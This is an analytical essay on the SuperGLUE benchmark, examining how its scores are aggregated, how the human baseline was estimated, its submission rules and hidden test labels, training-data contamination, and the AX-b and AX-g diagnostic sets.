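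In January, T5 + Meena's average was 0.11 points behind DeBERTa's, so it needed about 0.9 more points in total across the eight tasks to catch up. Two more correct answers on WSC, which has 146 items, would have added 1.4. When the leaders are this close, a few answers on one small task can change their order, even though the score averages eight tasks.

### Do other means put people first?

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, questioned the arithmetic mean and replaced it with the geometric and harmonic means. The geometric mean of eight scores is the eighth root of their product. The harmonic mean is eight divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. Both are lower than the arithmetic mean unless all the scores are equal, and both penalise a very low score more heavily.

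"How not to Lie with a Benchmark" (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) reported that ranking by either the geometric or the harmonic mean moved people from third place on SuperGLUE to first, and concluded that no model had yet reached the human level. People scored 88.7 (geometric) and 88.0 (harmonic), against 87.6 and 86.9 for DeBERTa.

But Shavrina and Malykh changed both the type of mean and the set of scores averaged. They averaged ten columns, adding the diagnostic sets AX-b and AX-g, which SuperGLUE reports but does not count. But for the arithmetic mean, they kept the official figure, which covers only the eight scored tasks. People were far ahead on both diagnostic sets, by 9.9 points on AX-b and 6.0 on AX-g. The next table separates the two changes.

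| Way of combining the scores | People | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| *Eight scored tasks* | | |
| Arithmetic mean (official) | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Geometric mean | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Harmonic mean | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Median | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Lowest task score | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| *Eight tasks and two diagnostic sets* | | |
| Arithmetic mean | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Geometric mean | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 88.0 | 86.9 |

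On the eight scored tasks, DeBERTa is ahead of humans whichever mean is used. Its lead grows from 0.5 points with the arithmetic mean to 1.2 with the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, because the lowest score in the comparison is the human one on MultiRC. When the two diagnostic sets are included, humans are ahead even with the arithmetic mean. The reversal that Shavrina and Malykh found therefore came from the diagnostic sets, not the type of mean.

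There may be a case for counting the diagnostic sets, since AX-b covers linguistic phenomena that the scored tasks miss. But AX-g would be a strange addition to any average, because a system that always gives the same answer would average 75 on its two metrics. It would score 50 on accuracy and 100 on the share of sentence pairs for which its answer stays the same when the pronoun's gender changes. The metric for AX-b can also be negative, and Shavrina and Malykh acknowledge that not every type of mean works with negative values.

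They also defend their choice by arguing that the harmonic mean is the appropriate way to average rates. That is true of some rates, such as speeds over equal distances, but a task score is closer to a probability. If someone picks one of five accuracy-scored tasks at random and then a random item from it, the chance that the system answers correctly is the arithmetic mean of the five accuracies. The other means have no such simple interpretation here, although a benchmark designer may still want to use them to penalize uneven results.

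*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for handling long texts, combines its category scores with the harmonic mean. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper gives 50.6, which looks like a slip). But when its developers ranked 26 models by the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, the rankings were nearly identical, with rank correlations of at least 0.995 and no model moving more than three places. This suggests that the type of mean matters less than the choice of what to average.

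*FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well language models use financial tools, checks whether its ranking depends on the choice of metrics. It recomputed the ranking of 13 models nine times, leaving out a different metric each time. The top three models were always the same, and the rank correlation with the published order never fell below 0.974. Using the median, or giving equal weight to two families of metrics, produced similar results. Leaving out one task at a time on SuperGLUE would have shown in January 2021 that the claim about human performance depended on MultiRC.

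### Ranking by votes

Other proposals keep only the order of the scores, not their size. They borrow methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into one decision, and treat each task as a voter and each system as a candidate. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several voting rules to 22 entries on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, including the human estimate, which ranked fourth by the official average.

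- Plurality counts first places. People won, with first place on four of the eight tasks.
- The Dowdall rule gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. People won again.
- Copeland's rule compares entries two at a time, with the one ahead on more tasks winning the pair, and subtracts each entry's defeats from its victories. People won with a score of 20.
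- Minimax ranks entries by their worst defeat in these pairings. People tied for first with Baidu's ERNIE because neither had lost to anyone.
- The Borda count gives an entry one point for every entry below it on each task. ERNIE stayed first, and the top six were much the same as under the official average.

People had a Copeland score of 20 against 21 opponents and no defeats, so they beat 20 entries and drew with one. The draw must have been with ERNIE, which was also undefeated. Because of this draw, Rofin and colleagues found no Condorcet winner, an entry that beats every other one head to head.

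People do so well under these rules because they beat the DeBERTa ensemble on five of the eight tasks in the January 2021 figures. Their 0.4-point lead on RTE counts as much as DeBERTa's 9.1-point lead on MultiRC. Voting therefore limits the effect of one odd score, such as the human score on MultiRC, but it turns tiny differences into full wins. The RTE lead corresponds to 12 answers out of 3,000, which is less than one standard error. As a partial remedy, Dehghani and colleagues mention sorting scores into one-point buckets and giving every system in a bucket the same rank. People and DeBERTa would then tie on RTE.

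Another disadvantage of voting rules on a public leaderboard is that adding a system can reverse the order of two others. This can't happen with an average, because the order of two systems then depends only on their own scores. Rofin and colleagues started with two random SuperGLUE entries, added the others one by one and counted how often a new entry changed the order of the original two. Over 50 runs, this happened 5.4 times on average with the Borda count, 2.0 with plurality and 0.9 with Copeland's rule, and never with the arithmetic mean. Plurality and Minimax also left 17 entries tied.

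In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. The conditions include that a third option must not affect the order of two others and that no single voter may decide everything. The theorem does not apply to the arithmetic mean, which uses the sizes of the scores, but the mean assumes that a point on WSC counts the same as a point on ReCoRD. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) takes up another solution, long known to social choice theorists, which is that sound aggregation is possible if the rankings follow certain patterns. Whether this helps a benchmark depends on whether its tasks rank systems in such a pattern.

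Voting may change the order of models less than the human results suggest. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) start from the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the separate task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. Finding it exactly takes too much computation when there are many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count. They ranked 24 SuperGLUE systems on the eight tasks and, here too, the two diagnostic sets. Their ranking had the same top three as the average and a Kendall correlation of 0.91 with it. When they dropped tasks at random, the Borda ranking stayed closer to its full version than the average did, which is a good argument for using it to check the official order.

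Rofin and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of only 0.24 between the Borda count and the average on SuperGLUE, but this is probably a calculation error. They take such low figures as evidence that the order of systems depends on the rule used to combine scores. However, they also found that both methods put the same five entries at the top and the same seven at the bottom. The two methods therefore agree on the order of at least 155 of the 231 pairs among the 22 entries, so the correlation cannot be lower than 0.34. The 0.91 from Colombo and colleagues is much more plausible.

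### Comparing systems item by item

*Better than Average* (2021) proposes comparing systems on each test item before combining the scores. It recommends the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from how often it outscores the others. In 296 evaluations across four language tasks, none of them from SuperGLUE, the choice between this model, the mean and the median changed which system ranked first in about 30% of cases.

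Counting the items on which each system beats the other would help less with SuperGLUE than with graded scores, such as those for translations or summaries, where one very bad output can pull down a mean. On a task scored by accuracy, each item is either right or wrong. A system that beats another on 30 items and loses on 20 has ten more correct answers, so counting wins always ranks two systems in the same order as comparing their averages. The method also requires item-by-item results, and the SuperGLUE leaderboard publishes only task scores.

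LMArena, a popular website where people compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one, uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that users want different things, such as creativity or conciseness, and that a single ranking can leave a large group with no suitable model near the top. It proposes using methods from social choice theory that guarantee such groups fair representation.

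Developers who use SuperGLUE to choose a model also have different needs. For each of the 22 entries, Rofin and colleagues searched for weights that would make it at least as good as every other entry in head-to-head comparisons. They found such weights for ten entries, but no weights worked for RoBERTa. T5 meets this condition, for example, if BoolQ accuracy and MultiRC exact match each get half the weight and the other metrics get none. Those weights might suit somebody building a system to answer questions about documents.

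## How the human baseline was estimated and what it can bear

The human average of 89.8, which DeBERTa passed by half a point in January 2021, combines results from five studies. Wang and colleagues tested people on BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC, and took the other four scores from earlier papers. The table shows how many test items people answered and how the researchers turned those answers into a score.

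| Task | Test items people answered | Answer that counts | Average hourly pay | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 of 3,245 | Majority of five people | $23.75 | 89.0 |
| CB | 100 of 250 | Majority of five | $23.75 | 95.8 macro F1; 98.9 accuracy |
| COPA | 100 of 500 | Majority of five | $23.75 | 100.0 |
| WSC | All 146 | Majority of five | $23.75 | 100.0 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five | $17 | 93.6 |
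| WiC | About 350 of 1,400 | Each person's own; four scores averaged | Not stated | 80.0 |
| MultiRC | Part of an earlier test set | Four people's answers combined | Not stated | 81.8 F1a; 51.9 exact match |
| ReCoRD | All 10,000 | One person per question | $3.60 | 91.7 F1; 91.3 exact match |

### Five trained crowdworkers and a vote

Wang and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In training, each worker read short instructions, answered up to 30 examples from the development set and checked each answer against the official one. Workers who finished at least five examples and scored at or above the median could move on to the test. Five of them answered each test item, and the majority answer counted as the human one. The estimate of workers' pay comes from TurkerView, a website that tracks what such jobs pay.

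They used the same method for the two unscored diagnostic sets. People scored 88% on AX-b, after practising on RTE examples, and 99.7% on AX-g.

A majority vote of five workers is usually more accurate than a typical worker in the group. If each worker were right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time. The perfect human scores on COPA and WSC therefore reflect a small panel's votes, and a single worker would probably have made some mistakes.

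The training that served as an entry test may have been easier to pass than it looks. Nangia and Bowman, whose procedure the SuperGLUE team adapted, warned that their workers could change an answer after seeing the official one, so training could not screen out many people. SuperGLUE workers were told to click a "Check Work" button before submitting, so their training probably had the same weakness.

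WSC shows how much a human score depends on such details. When Nangia and Bowman tested people on the same material in GLUE's WNLI format, a vote of five scored 95.9. The question format, training and pay all differed from those behind SuperGLUE's vote. Nangia and Bowman also cite a 2015 study in which individual crowdworkers averaged 92.1 on the public Winograd sentences. If Wang and colleagues had used 95.9 for WSC, the human average would have been 89.3.

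For CB, workers rated how certain the speaker was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers grouped the ratings into SuperGLUE's three labels. The practice examples came from the ambiguous passages that the benchmark leaves out. The resulting accuracy was 98.9%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 100 produces. One mistake in 87 to 95 items does, so the researchers probably dropped a few items, perhaps those with tied votes.

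The macro F1 of 95.8 is also consistent with a single mistake, if that mistake was on one of only four or five neutral items in the sample. One more such mistake would have lowered the overall human average by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is most of DeBERTa's lead.

### Four scores from earlier papers

The methods behind the other four scores were common at the time but are not interchangeable. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of benchmarks, lists several ways researchers measured human performance: averaging individual judges' scores, taking a majority vote, measuring annotator agreement, or testing the dataset's creators as experts. SuperGLUE's average combines scores from the first two methods.

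Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, compared these methods and concluded that the human baselines were unreliable. People answered only 3% of BoolQ's test questions, for example, while systems answer all of them. They call this difference in test items the most glaring problem, but it is one of the milder ones, because a small random sample makes an estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. Their other complaints, about voting, pay and labels, matter more.

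The human estimate for RTE came from the method closest to Wang and colleagues' own. Nangia and Bowman admitted workers who got at least 65% of the practice examples right, then took the majority label from five workers on each of 500 test items. On the items where all five workers agreed, the score was 97.4. Nangia and Bowman called their estimates conservative, and their result on GLUE's grammar task supports this, since their crowdworkers scored 4.9 points below a panel of linguistics PhD students.

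#### WiC: single people and no dictionary

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave four people 100 WiC pairs each, with 50 pairs shared between two of them. The four scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%. None was a lexicographer, and none saw a list of the word's senses. The researchers acknowledged that definitions would have raised the scores substantially, but withheld them to match the conditions of a system that learns without a dictionary.

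There was also no vote, but the 50 shared pairs give a rough idea of what one would have changed. Two people who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes should agree on 68% of pairs. These two agreed on 80%, which suggests that they often disagreed with the same dictionary labels.

Suppose that everyone disagrees with the dictionary on the same fixed share of pairs and makes random slips on the rest. The two figures then imply that people disagree with the dictionary on about 9% of pairs and slip on about 12% of the others, so a majority vote of five would score about 90. That would raise the overall human average by 1.25 points to 91.0, above every system on the leaderboard in January 2021. Fifty pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the choice between averaging and voting could easily have decided whether people or the best system scored higher.

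A system can also score close to 80 on WiC without understanding the sentences. In *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021), researchers matched the test sentences to WordNet's published examples, which identified both senses in about half the pairs, and guessed at random on the rest. This method got 76.1% of the test set right, more than the best system they cite.

#### ReCoRD: questions that people had already answered

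Zhang and colleagues report a human F1 of 91.69, based on one additional worker per test question. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the pay of $3.60 an hour could explain why systems did so much better than people on this task. That is possible, but Zhang and colleagues give this rate for the earlier stage, in which workers checked the questions, and conditions may have differed in the final test.

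Using one worker instead of five probably lowered the human score, but keeping only questions that two earlier workers had answered correctly raised it by an unknown and possibly large amount. CB's agreement filter probably had a similar effect.

#### MultiRC: a different test set

Four native English speakers answered the MultiRC questions, and Khashabi and colleagues averaged their decisions on each answer option. People had an F1a of 81.8 and an exact match of 51.9 on the test items they answered. Wang and colleagues marked both with an asterisk because the scores come from a smaller test set than SuperGLUE's.

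The University of Pennsylvania released the second of SuperGLUE's two batches of test questions in spring 2019, a year after the human study. People and systems therefore answered partly different questions, and nobody has shown that the two batches are equally hard.

Declerck and colleagues miss this problem. They record that people answered the entire MultiRC test set, and they repeat the SuperGLUE paper's miscount of 166 items. They also treat the gap between the human F1 score of 81.8 and 100 as an "18.2% human error rate", but F1 is not the share of correct answers. If people wrongly accepted options about as often as they wrongly rejected them, they misjudged roughly 16% of the options.

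The human baseline here also depends on which figure is chosen. The same study reports a human F1 of 86.4 on the development set, averaging precision and recall by question, and the abstract on the paper's official page gives 88.1. Wang and colleagues were right to use 81.8, since it follows the definition of F1a they apply to systems, but it is the lowest figure available. The exact match of 51.9 does not appear in an early copy of the paper, and its origin is unclear.

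### Did the metrics favour machines?

Systems passed people on the reading tasks long before they passed them on the average. In October 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reported an average of 88.9 for Google's largest T5 model. The model scored 88.1 on F1a and 63.3 on exact match for MultiRC, and 94.1 and 93.4 on the two ReCoRD metrics. People were still ahead by 5.2 points on COPA and 6.2 on WSC.

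The T5 researchers thought the large lead on the reading tasks might mean that the metrics were biased towards machine-made answers. They didn't test this, and the details of the tasks offer little support for it. ReCoRD's exact match could penalise a person for an unusual spelling, but workers using Zhang and colleagues' interface clicked on a name in the passage instead of typing it. On MultiRC, both people and systems mark each option true or false, so differences in wording can't affect the score.

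Training on the official labels is a better explanation. One MultiRC question, which Declerck and colleagues reprint, asks for "the two" people that a pair of characters plan to murder. The official key marks "Miriam and Bruno's father" as correct, but also "Bruno's father" and "Guy's wife" separately. A careful reader could easily reject the last two, because each names only one person. A system trained on 27,243 labelled options can learn that partial answers usually count as true, and it then gains on exact match wherever a person applied a stricter standard.

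*English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021), a survey from the same month as DeBERTa's result, calls the notion of human performance "problematic". The term's meaning varies widely across its examples. Some datasets report separate scores for experts and non-experts, while MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, uses the exam's 60% pass mark in place of a human score.

### Wrong and disputable labels

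Declerck and colleagues looked through the tasks with low human scores and found wrong labels in several. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, although the passage calls shower gel "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". According to another BoolQ label, a football player can be substituted twice in a match.

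In MultiRC, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect for the same question. Another question asks how old an art collector was when he died. According to the paragraph he was 81, but the answer key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" correct and "81" incorrect. A reader who understood the paragraph could get full marks on that question only by luck, so errors like these lower a careful reader's exact match score.

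Some of their other examples are less convincing. They object to a CB item in which a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it" and the official label is that the speaker rejects abolition. They are right that not believing something is different from believing the opposite, but CB asks what the speaker is committed to, and English speakers normally use "I don't think they should" to mean that they think they shouldn't. They also argue that such patterns confuse people, which is hard to reconcile with a human accuracy of 98.9%.

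In RTE, they question the label on a text in which a company "claims" that former employees revealed trade secrets. The text is labeled as not implying that trade secrets were stolen, which seems correct, since a claim can be false.

Declerck and colleagues picked out examples and did not estimate how common such errors are. The human score on BoolQ, 89.0, is almost the same as the 90% of labels that the dataset's creators confirmed in their own check, so it may reflect the quality of the labels more than the limits of human reading. By 2023 the best system had reached 92.4 on BoolQ, according to leaderboard figures in Declerck and colleagues' paper. If the 90% is accurate, a system with that score is probably reproducing some of the mistaken labels.

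GLUE provides some evidence that unclear items reduce the measured gap between people and systems. People led BERT by 6.6 points over all the items Nangia and Bowman tested, and by 10.2 points on the items where all five workers agreed.

#### The Copenhagen experiment

To check WiC, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022 to judge six pairs from the dataset. The table shows their answers.

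| Word and contexts | Official label | Said "same" | Said "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| line: a dead phone line / "A dedicated line" | Same | 11 | 14 |
| love: a mother's love / the theatre as a first love | Different | 9 | 16 |
| work: dough that doesn't work easily / "Work the phones" | Different | 9 | 16 |
| fall: "Fall asleep" / "fell to pieces" | Same | 7 | 17 |
| picture: a picture of life in Poland / a picture of himself | Different | 18 | 7 |
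| take: sugar in coffee / a reading of earth tremors | Different | 4 | 21 |

The majority matched the official label on only three of the six pairs, and 52% of individual answers were correct, about what guessing would achieve. More voters would not have helped with "fall" or "picture", because most people disagreed with the dictionary on those pairs.

The experiment can't show how many WiC pairs are disputable, because the researchers evidently chose some of the six pairs for looking doubtful. Three of them also appear in the researchers' list of ambiguous or wrongly labelled items. The original human test, in which people averaged 80% on a random sample, is better evidence about the dataset as a whole.

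### What "above human performance" meant in January 2021

The formula used for the standard errors of DeBERTa's scores can also be applied to the human scores. It gives a standard error of 3.1 points on BoolQ, 2.1 on WiC, about 1.7 on CB, 1.1 on RTE and 0.3 on ReCoRD. The number of MultiRC questions that people answered is unknown, but if it was 500, the standard error would be about 2.1 points. For COPA the formula gives zero because people made no mistakes, although 100 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 97%. The human score on WSC has no sampling error because people answered the whole test set.

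Combining these figures in the same way as for DeBERTa gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the human average. DeBERTa's standard error was about 0.33, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.7, larger than DeBERTa's lead of 0.5 points. Four more correct human votes on the 100 BoolQ questions would have erased that lead, and one more would have erased the lead of the single DeBERTa model.

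Microsoft's claim that DeBERTa had surpassed human performance was true in a narrow sense. The model's average score was higher than the human baseline, which combined votes by selected crowdworkers on small samples, the mean score of four individuals who had no dictionary, one worker's answer per question on pre-filtered news items, and four people's answers to a partly different MultiRC test. The comparison does not show that DeBERTa understood English better than a person, or even that it would score higher again if the comparison were repeated on the same eight tasks.

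The 91.3 of October 2022 is a stronger result, since a lead of 1.5 points is about two standard errors. But the standard error covers only chance. It doesn't account for the choice between averages and votes, which makes a difference of more than a point by the rough calculation for WiC, or for the fact that people had up to 30 practice examples while systems had thousands. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman performance, and that without a fair experiment nobody could claim the opposite either.

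### What the baseline was good for

Wang and colleagues presented 89.8 as an estimate. Their results table labels the row "Human (est.)", and they call their baselines "admittedly conservative". They published the pay, the instructions and the sample sizes, so others could criticise the baselines in detail. The appendix omits how many people took part and who they were.

In 2019 the human baseline only had to show that the new benchmark left room for improvement, and it did this well. The best system scored 18.3 points below people, about 25 times the sampling uncertainty, and none of the flaws described here could explain more than a small part of that gap. The baseline also let Wang and colleagues see which tasks had the most room, such as WSC, where the gap was about 35 points.

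A cautious estimate of human performance can show that a system is well behind people, but it can't reliably show that a system has overtaken them. If trained crowdworkers with brief instructions beat a system by 18 points, better-prepared people would presumably beat it by at least as much. But if a system beats those crowdworkers by half a point, nobody knows how it would do against people with better instructions, more practice and more time. The estimate stayed the same between 2019 and 2021, but readers began using it to judge whether systems had passed humans, and it was too rough for that.

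Declerck and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers train people thoroughly, pay them well, describe who they were and publish each person's answers. If the individual answers had been published, anyone could have recalculated the human scores under a different voting rule, and readers would not have to guess how a vote would have changed the human score on WiC.

More recent guidance goes further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people were tested, their qualifications, and how they were recruited and paid. Developers must also disclose important differences between the human test and the AI test. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why and provide another way to interpret the score. Under this standard, the asterisk beside the MultiRC figures would have had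 to accompany every claim that relied on them.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, solved examples, answer format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. SuperGLUE's human tests meet almost none of these conditions. Equal conditions would also be hard to achieve for any benchmark that allows fine-tuning, because people can't be expected to study a training set as large as ReCoRD's 100,730 questions before the test.

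The paper *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues against using a single human average, since the result depends on the mix of tasks and on who took part. It proposes reporting, for each ability, where a system falls in the full range of human performance. SuperGLUE's data could not support such a report. A majority vote of five people does not show how individuals performed, and only WiC has published individual scores, for four people.

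Most benchmark developers do not yet follow this advice. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human test-takers.

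## Submission rules, hidden test labels and the unscored diagnostic sets

SuperGLUE's test inputs are public, but only the server that scores predictions holds the labels. Wang and colleagues meant the benchmark to be a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress", and most of the rules serve that aim.

### What developers may and may not do

Each user can submit at most twice a day and six times a month. Without this limit, a developer could work out the hidden WSC labels by changing one answer at a time and resubmitting, since each answer changes WSC accuracy by 0.7 points. At six submissions a month, this method reveals at most 72 of the 146 labels in a year.

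The submission limit does less to prevent lucky results. If a team submits six equally good systems at DeBERTa's level and publicises the best result, that result will by chance be about 0.14 points above the six systems' average if they share 90% of their errors, and about 0.3 points above it if they share half. The gaps between the top three systems in July 2021 were 0.1 and 0.2 points.

Developers may train on any other public or private data, subject to four restrictions:

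- They must use SuperGLUE's own versions of the eight datasets. Some other public copies are split differently, so a developer who trained on one could be training on test questions.
- They may not use the test inputs in developing a system, even without labels.
- They may not use the annotated example sentences in WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary that supplied WiC's labels. This rules out answering WiC questions by looking up the test sentences in WordNet.
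- A system may not share information between test items. WSC's 146 items cover only about 51 pronouns, so a system that compared all the items about one pronoun could say "yes" to the likeliest noun and "no" to the rest. That would bring back the multiple-choice format that the SuperGLUE team had deliberately avoided.

Developers must also name and cite every dataset they use, including the benchmark's own, or the leaderboard will not list their paper.

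The server receives only predictions, so it can't check how a system produced them. Vega v2, from a team at the Chinese company JD.com, took first place on 8 October 2022, but it is hard to judge whether it followed the rules, even from the team's own technical report. That report, *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), describes a step called "transductive fine-tuning". The term usually means adapting a model to the inputs it will have to label, which would break the second restriction if those were test inputs. The algorithm in the report doesn't specify which inputs the step uses, so the step may well have been legitimate.

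Apart from these restrictions, any method is eligible. The eight tasks need not share a model, or even a starting point for training. DecaNLP, a 2018 benchmark that Wang and colleagues discuss, was much stricter. It turned all its tasks into question answering and banned parameters that served only one task. SuperGLUE's looser rule suits research on training methods but weakens claims about general ability. The Vega v2 team, for example, used different procedures for different tasks. A SuperGLUE score can therefore come from eight specialised systems, each tuned with data that nobody outside the team has seen, so "the model" that beat people on average may not be a single model.

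### How secret the answers are

Some of the test labels are much better protected than others. The makers of the Winograd challenge gave the WSC test items to the SuperGLUE team privately, and MultiRC's makers held back their test questions. COPA's answers, however, have been public since 2011, which let Kavumba and colleagues sort its test questions into easy and hard. RTE has 3,000 test items, the same number as the test sets from the four original competitions combined (800, 800, 800 and 600), so many of its answers are probably public too. CB's source data is in a public repository, where a developer could look up the annotators' ratings for a test passage and work out the label.

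Contamination, in which test material gets into a model's pretraining text by accident, is harder to avoid than deliberate cheating. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of the web text that Google used to train T5, separates two cases. If the text contains both inputs and labels, the test set is no longer suitable for evaluating the model. If it contains only the inputs, the effect is less clear.

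*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) gives the most complete contamination figures for SuperGLUE. The researchers searched four large text collections for each test item and counted it as contaminated if all its input fields appeared in the same document, even if they weren't next to each other. They ignored the labels. The table gives the percentage of test items that were contaminated.

| Test set | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
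|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CB | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| COPA | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReCoRD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RTE | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67.5 |
| WiC | 64.4 | 49.4 | 18.6 | 60.2 |
| AX-b | 2.0 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| AX-g | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

RedPajama contains all 500 COPA test questions, while the other collections contain between three and six. This is probably because RedPajama includes code from GitHub, where people store copies of datasets. Such copies would often include the answers.

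WiC's high figures in all four collections probably have a different cause. Its contexts are usage examples from dictionaries, so a web page that reproduces a dictionary entry can contain both contexts of a pair even if nobody copied the benchmark. Such a page still reveals the label if the entry lists both examples under one sense. The ban on WiC's source data can't prevent a model from being pretrained on these pages.

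The zero match counts for ReCoRD are weak evidence that its source articles are absent. Its questions have a blank where the published sentence has a name, so an exact search can't match them to the original article. The search did not cover SuperGLUE's WSC, but it did cover GLUE's WNLI, which uses the same test material. It found only three of WNLI's 146 test items, all in RedPajama.

*What's In My Big Data?* concludes that contamination makes benchmarks like SuperGLUE "unusable for fair model evaluation". This is a reasonable warning about COPA, RTE and WiC, which together supply three eighths of the SuperGLUE score. It is too strong for the benchmark as a whole, because the search ignored labels and found almost nothing for the other four scored tasks in the table. A later community register, *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), also lists SuperGLUE among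 the evaluation sets found in RedPajama's second version, but it includes any dataset with a contaminated share above zero.

### Does contamination raise scores?

The usual way to check whether test items in the training text affected a model's score is to remove the suspicious items and score the model again. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that OpenAI tried to delete test material from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left much of it in place. The researchers then flagged every test item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text and compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged items with its score on all of them. They flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed. They also looked closely at three reading datasets outside SuperGLUE, and in every overlap they inspected, the training text contained the passage but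 not the question and answer.

BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, so most large collections of web text will contain them. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found very high overlap between BoolQ and a 100-billion-token sample of educational web text, much of it in the passages. Training on a passage may give a model useful background, but the model still has to answer the question.

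Two Google papers give figures for the development sets, whose labels are public. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced the FLAN model, flagged 755 of BoolQ's 3,270 questions and 9 of COPA's 100 as possibly seen in training. FLAN's accuracy on BoolQ was 76.5% on all questions and 76.3% on the unflagged ones. On COPA it was 88.0% and 87.9%. Of the remaining datasets, ReCoRD was one of only two on which the score fell by more than 1%. The researchers suggest that having seen the whole sentence helps a model more when the task is to complete it, which fits how ReCoRD's questions were made.

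*GLaM* followed the same method, but flagged 3,013 of the same 3,270 BoolQ questions and only 3 of the 100 COPA questions. GLaM was trained on less text than FLAN, so it should have had fewer matches on BoolQ. The difference probably comes from search details such as how long a match must be or whether it covers the passage. Counts of flagged items from different papers are therefore not comparable.

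Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four ways of detecting contamination on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. They found that earlier reports had often underestimated its effect. They estimated that contamination had raised the largest Llama model's score on one benchmark by 25%. COPA was the only SuperGLUE task they tested. They flagged up to about half of its questions as contaminated but found no significant gain for any model.

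COPA may be too small for this test. If half of its 500 test questions are clean and a model gets 80% of those right, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a gain of less than about five points would not be significant. Singh and colleagues note that COPA's curves rise somewhat as they flag more questions, and that they can't distinguish this from noise with their method. Their result rules out a very large effect on COPA for those models, but not one as small as the gaps between the top systems on the leaderboard.

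### AX-b: Matthews correlation

Every submission must also include predictions for two unscored diagnostic sets. One of them, AX-b, is GLUE's diagnostic set with the labels "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into "not entailment". It has 1,104 sentence pairs, according to TensorFlow, the Google machine-learning library that distributes the data. Experts wrote the pairs and tagged each one with the phenomenon it tests. The best GLUE systems did worse than guessing on some of these phenomena, including downward monotonicity, the pattern by which "no dogs barked" implies "no poodles barked".

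Wang and colleagues ask developers to label AX-b with the same model that they used for RTE. The metric is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of pairs the system correctly labels as entailments, and TN is the number it correctly labels as non-entailments. FP counts false entailments, and FN counts missed entailments. The result is 1 for a perfect system, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a system that is always wrong. The human estimate is 0.77.

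Unlike accuracy, MCC does not reward a system for always choosing the more common label. A system that never answers "entailment" has no true or false positives, so the numerator and denominator of the MCC formula are both zero, and scoring programs treat the result as 0. In a two-item example from Hugging Face, a system that always gives the same answer scores 0.0.

### AX-g: accuracy and gender parity

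AX-g tests for gender bias with 356 entailment problems adapted from the Winogender sentences. The problems come in 178 pairs, and the two in a pair differ only in the gender of one pronoun. A pair might contain "The technician told the customer that he had finished the repair" and the same sentence with "she", each followed by the statement "The technician had finished the repair". The correct answer is the same for both, so a system that changes its answer has reacted to the pronoun's gender.

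The two metrics are accuracy and the gender parity score, the share of pairs in which both examples get the same answer. People scored 99.7 on accuracy and 99.3 on parity.

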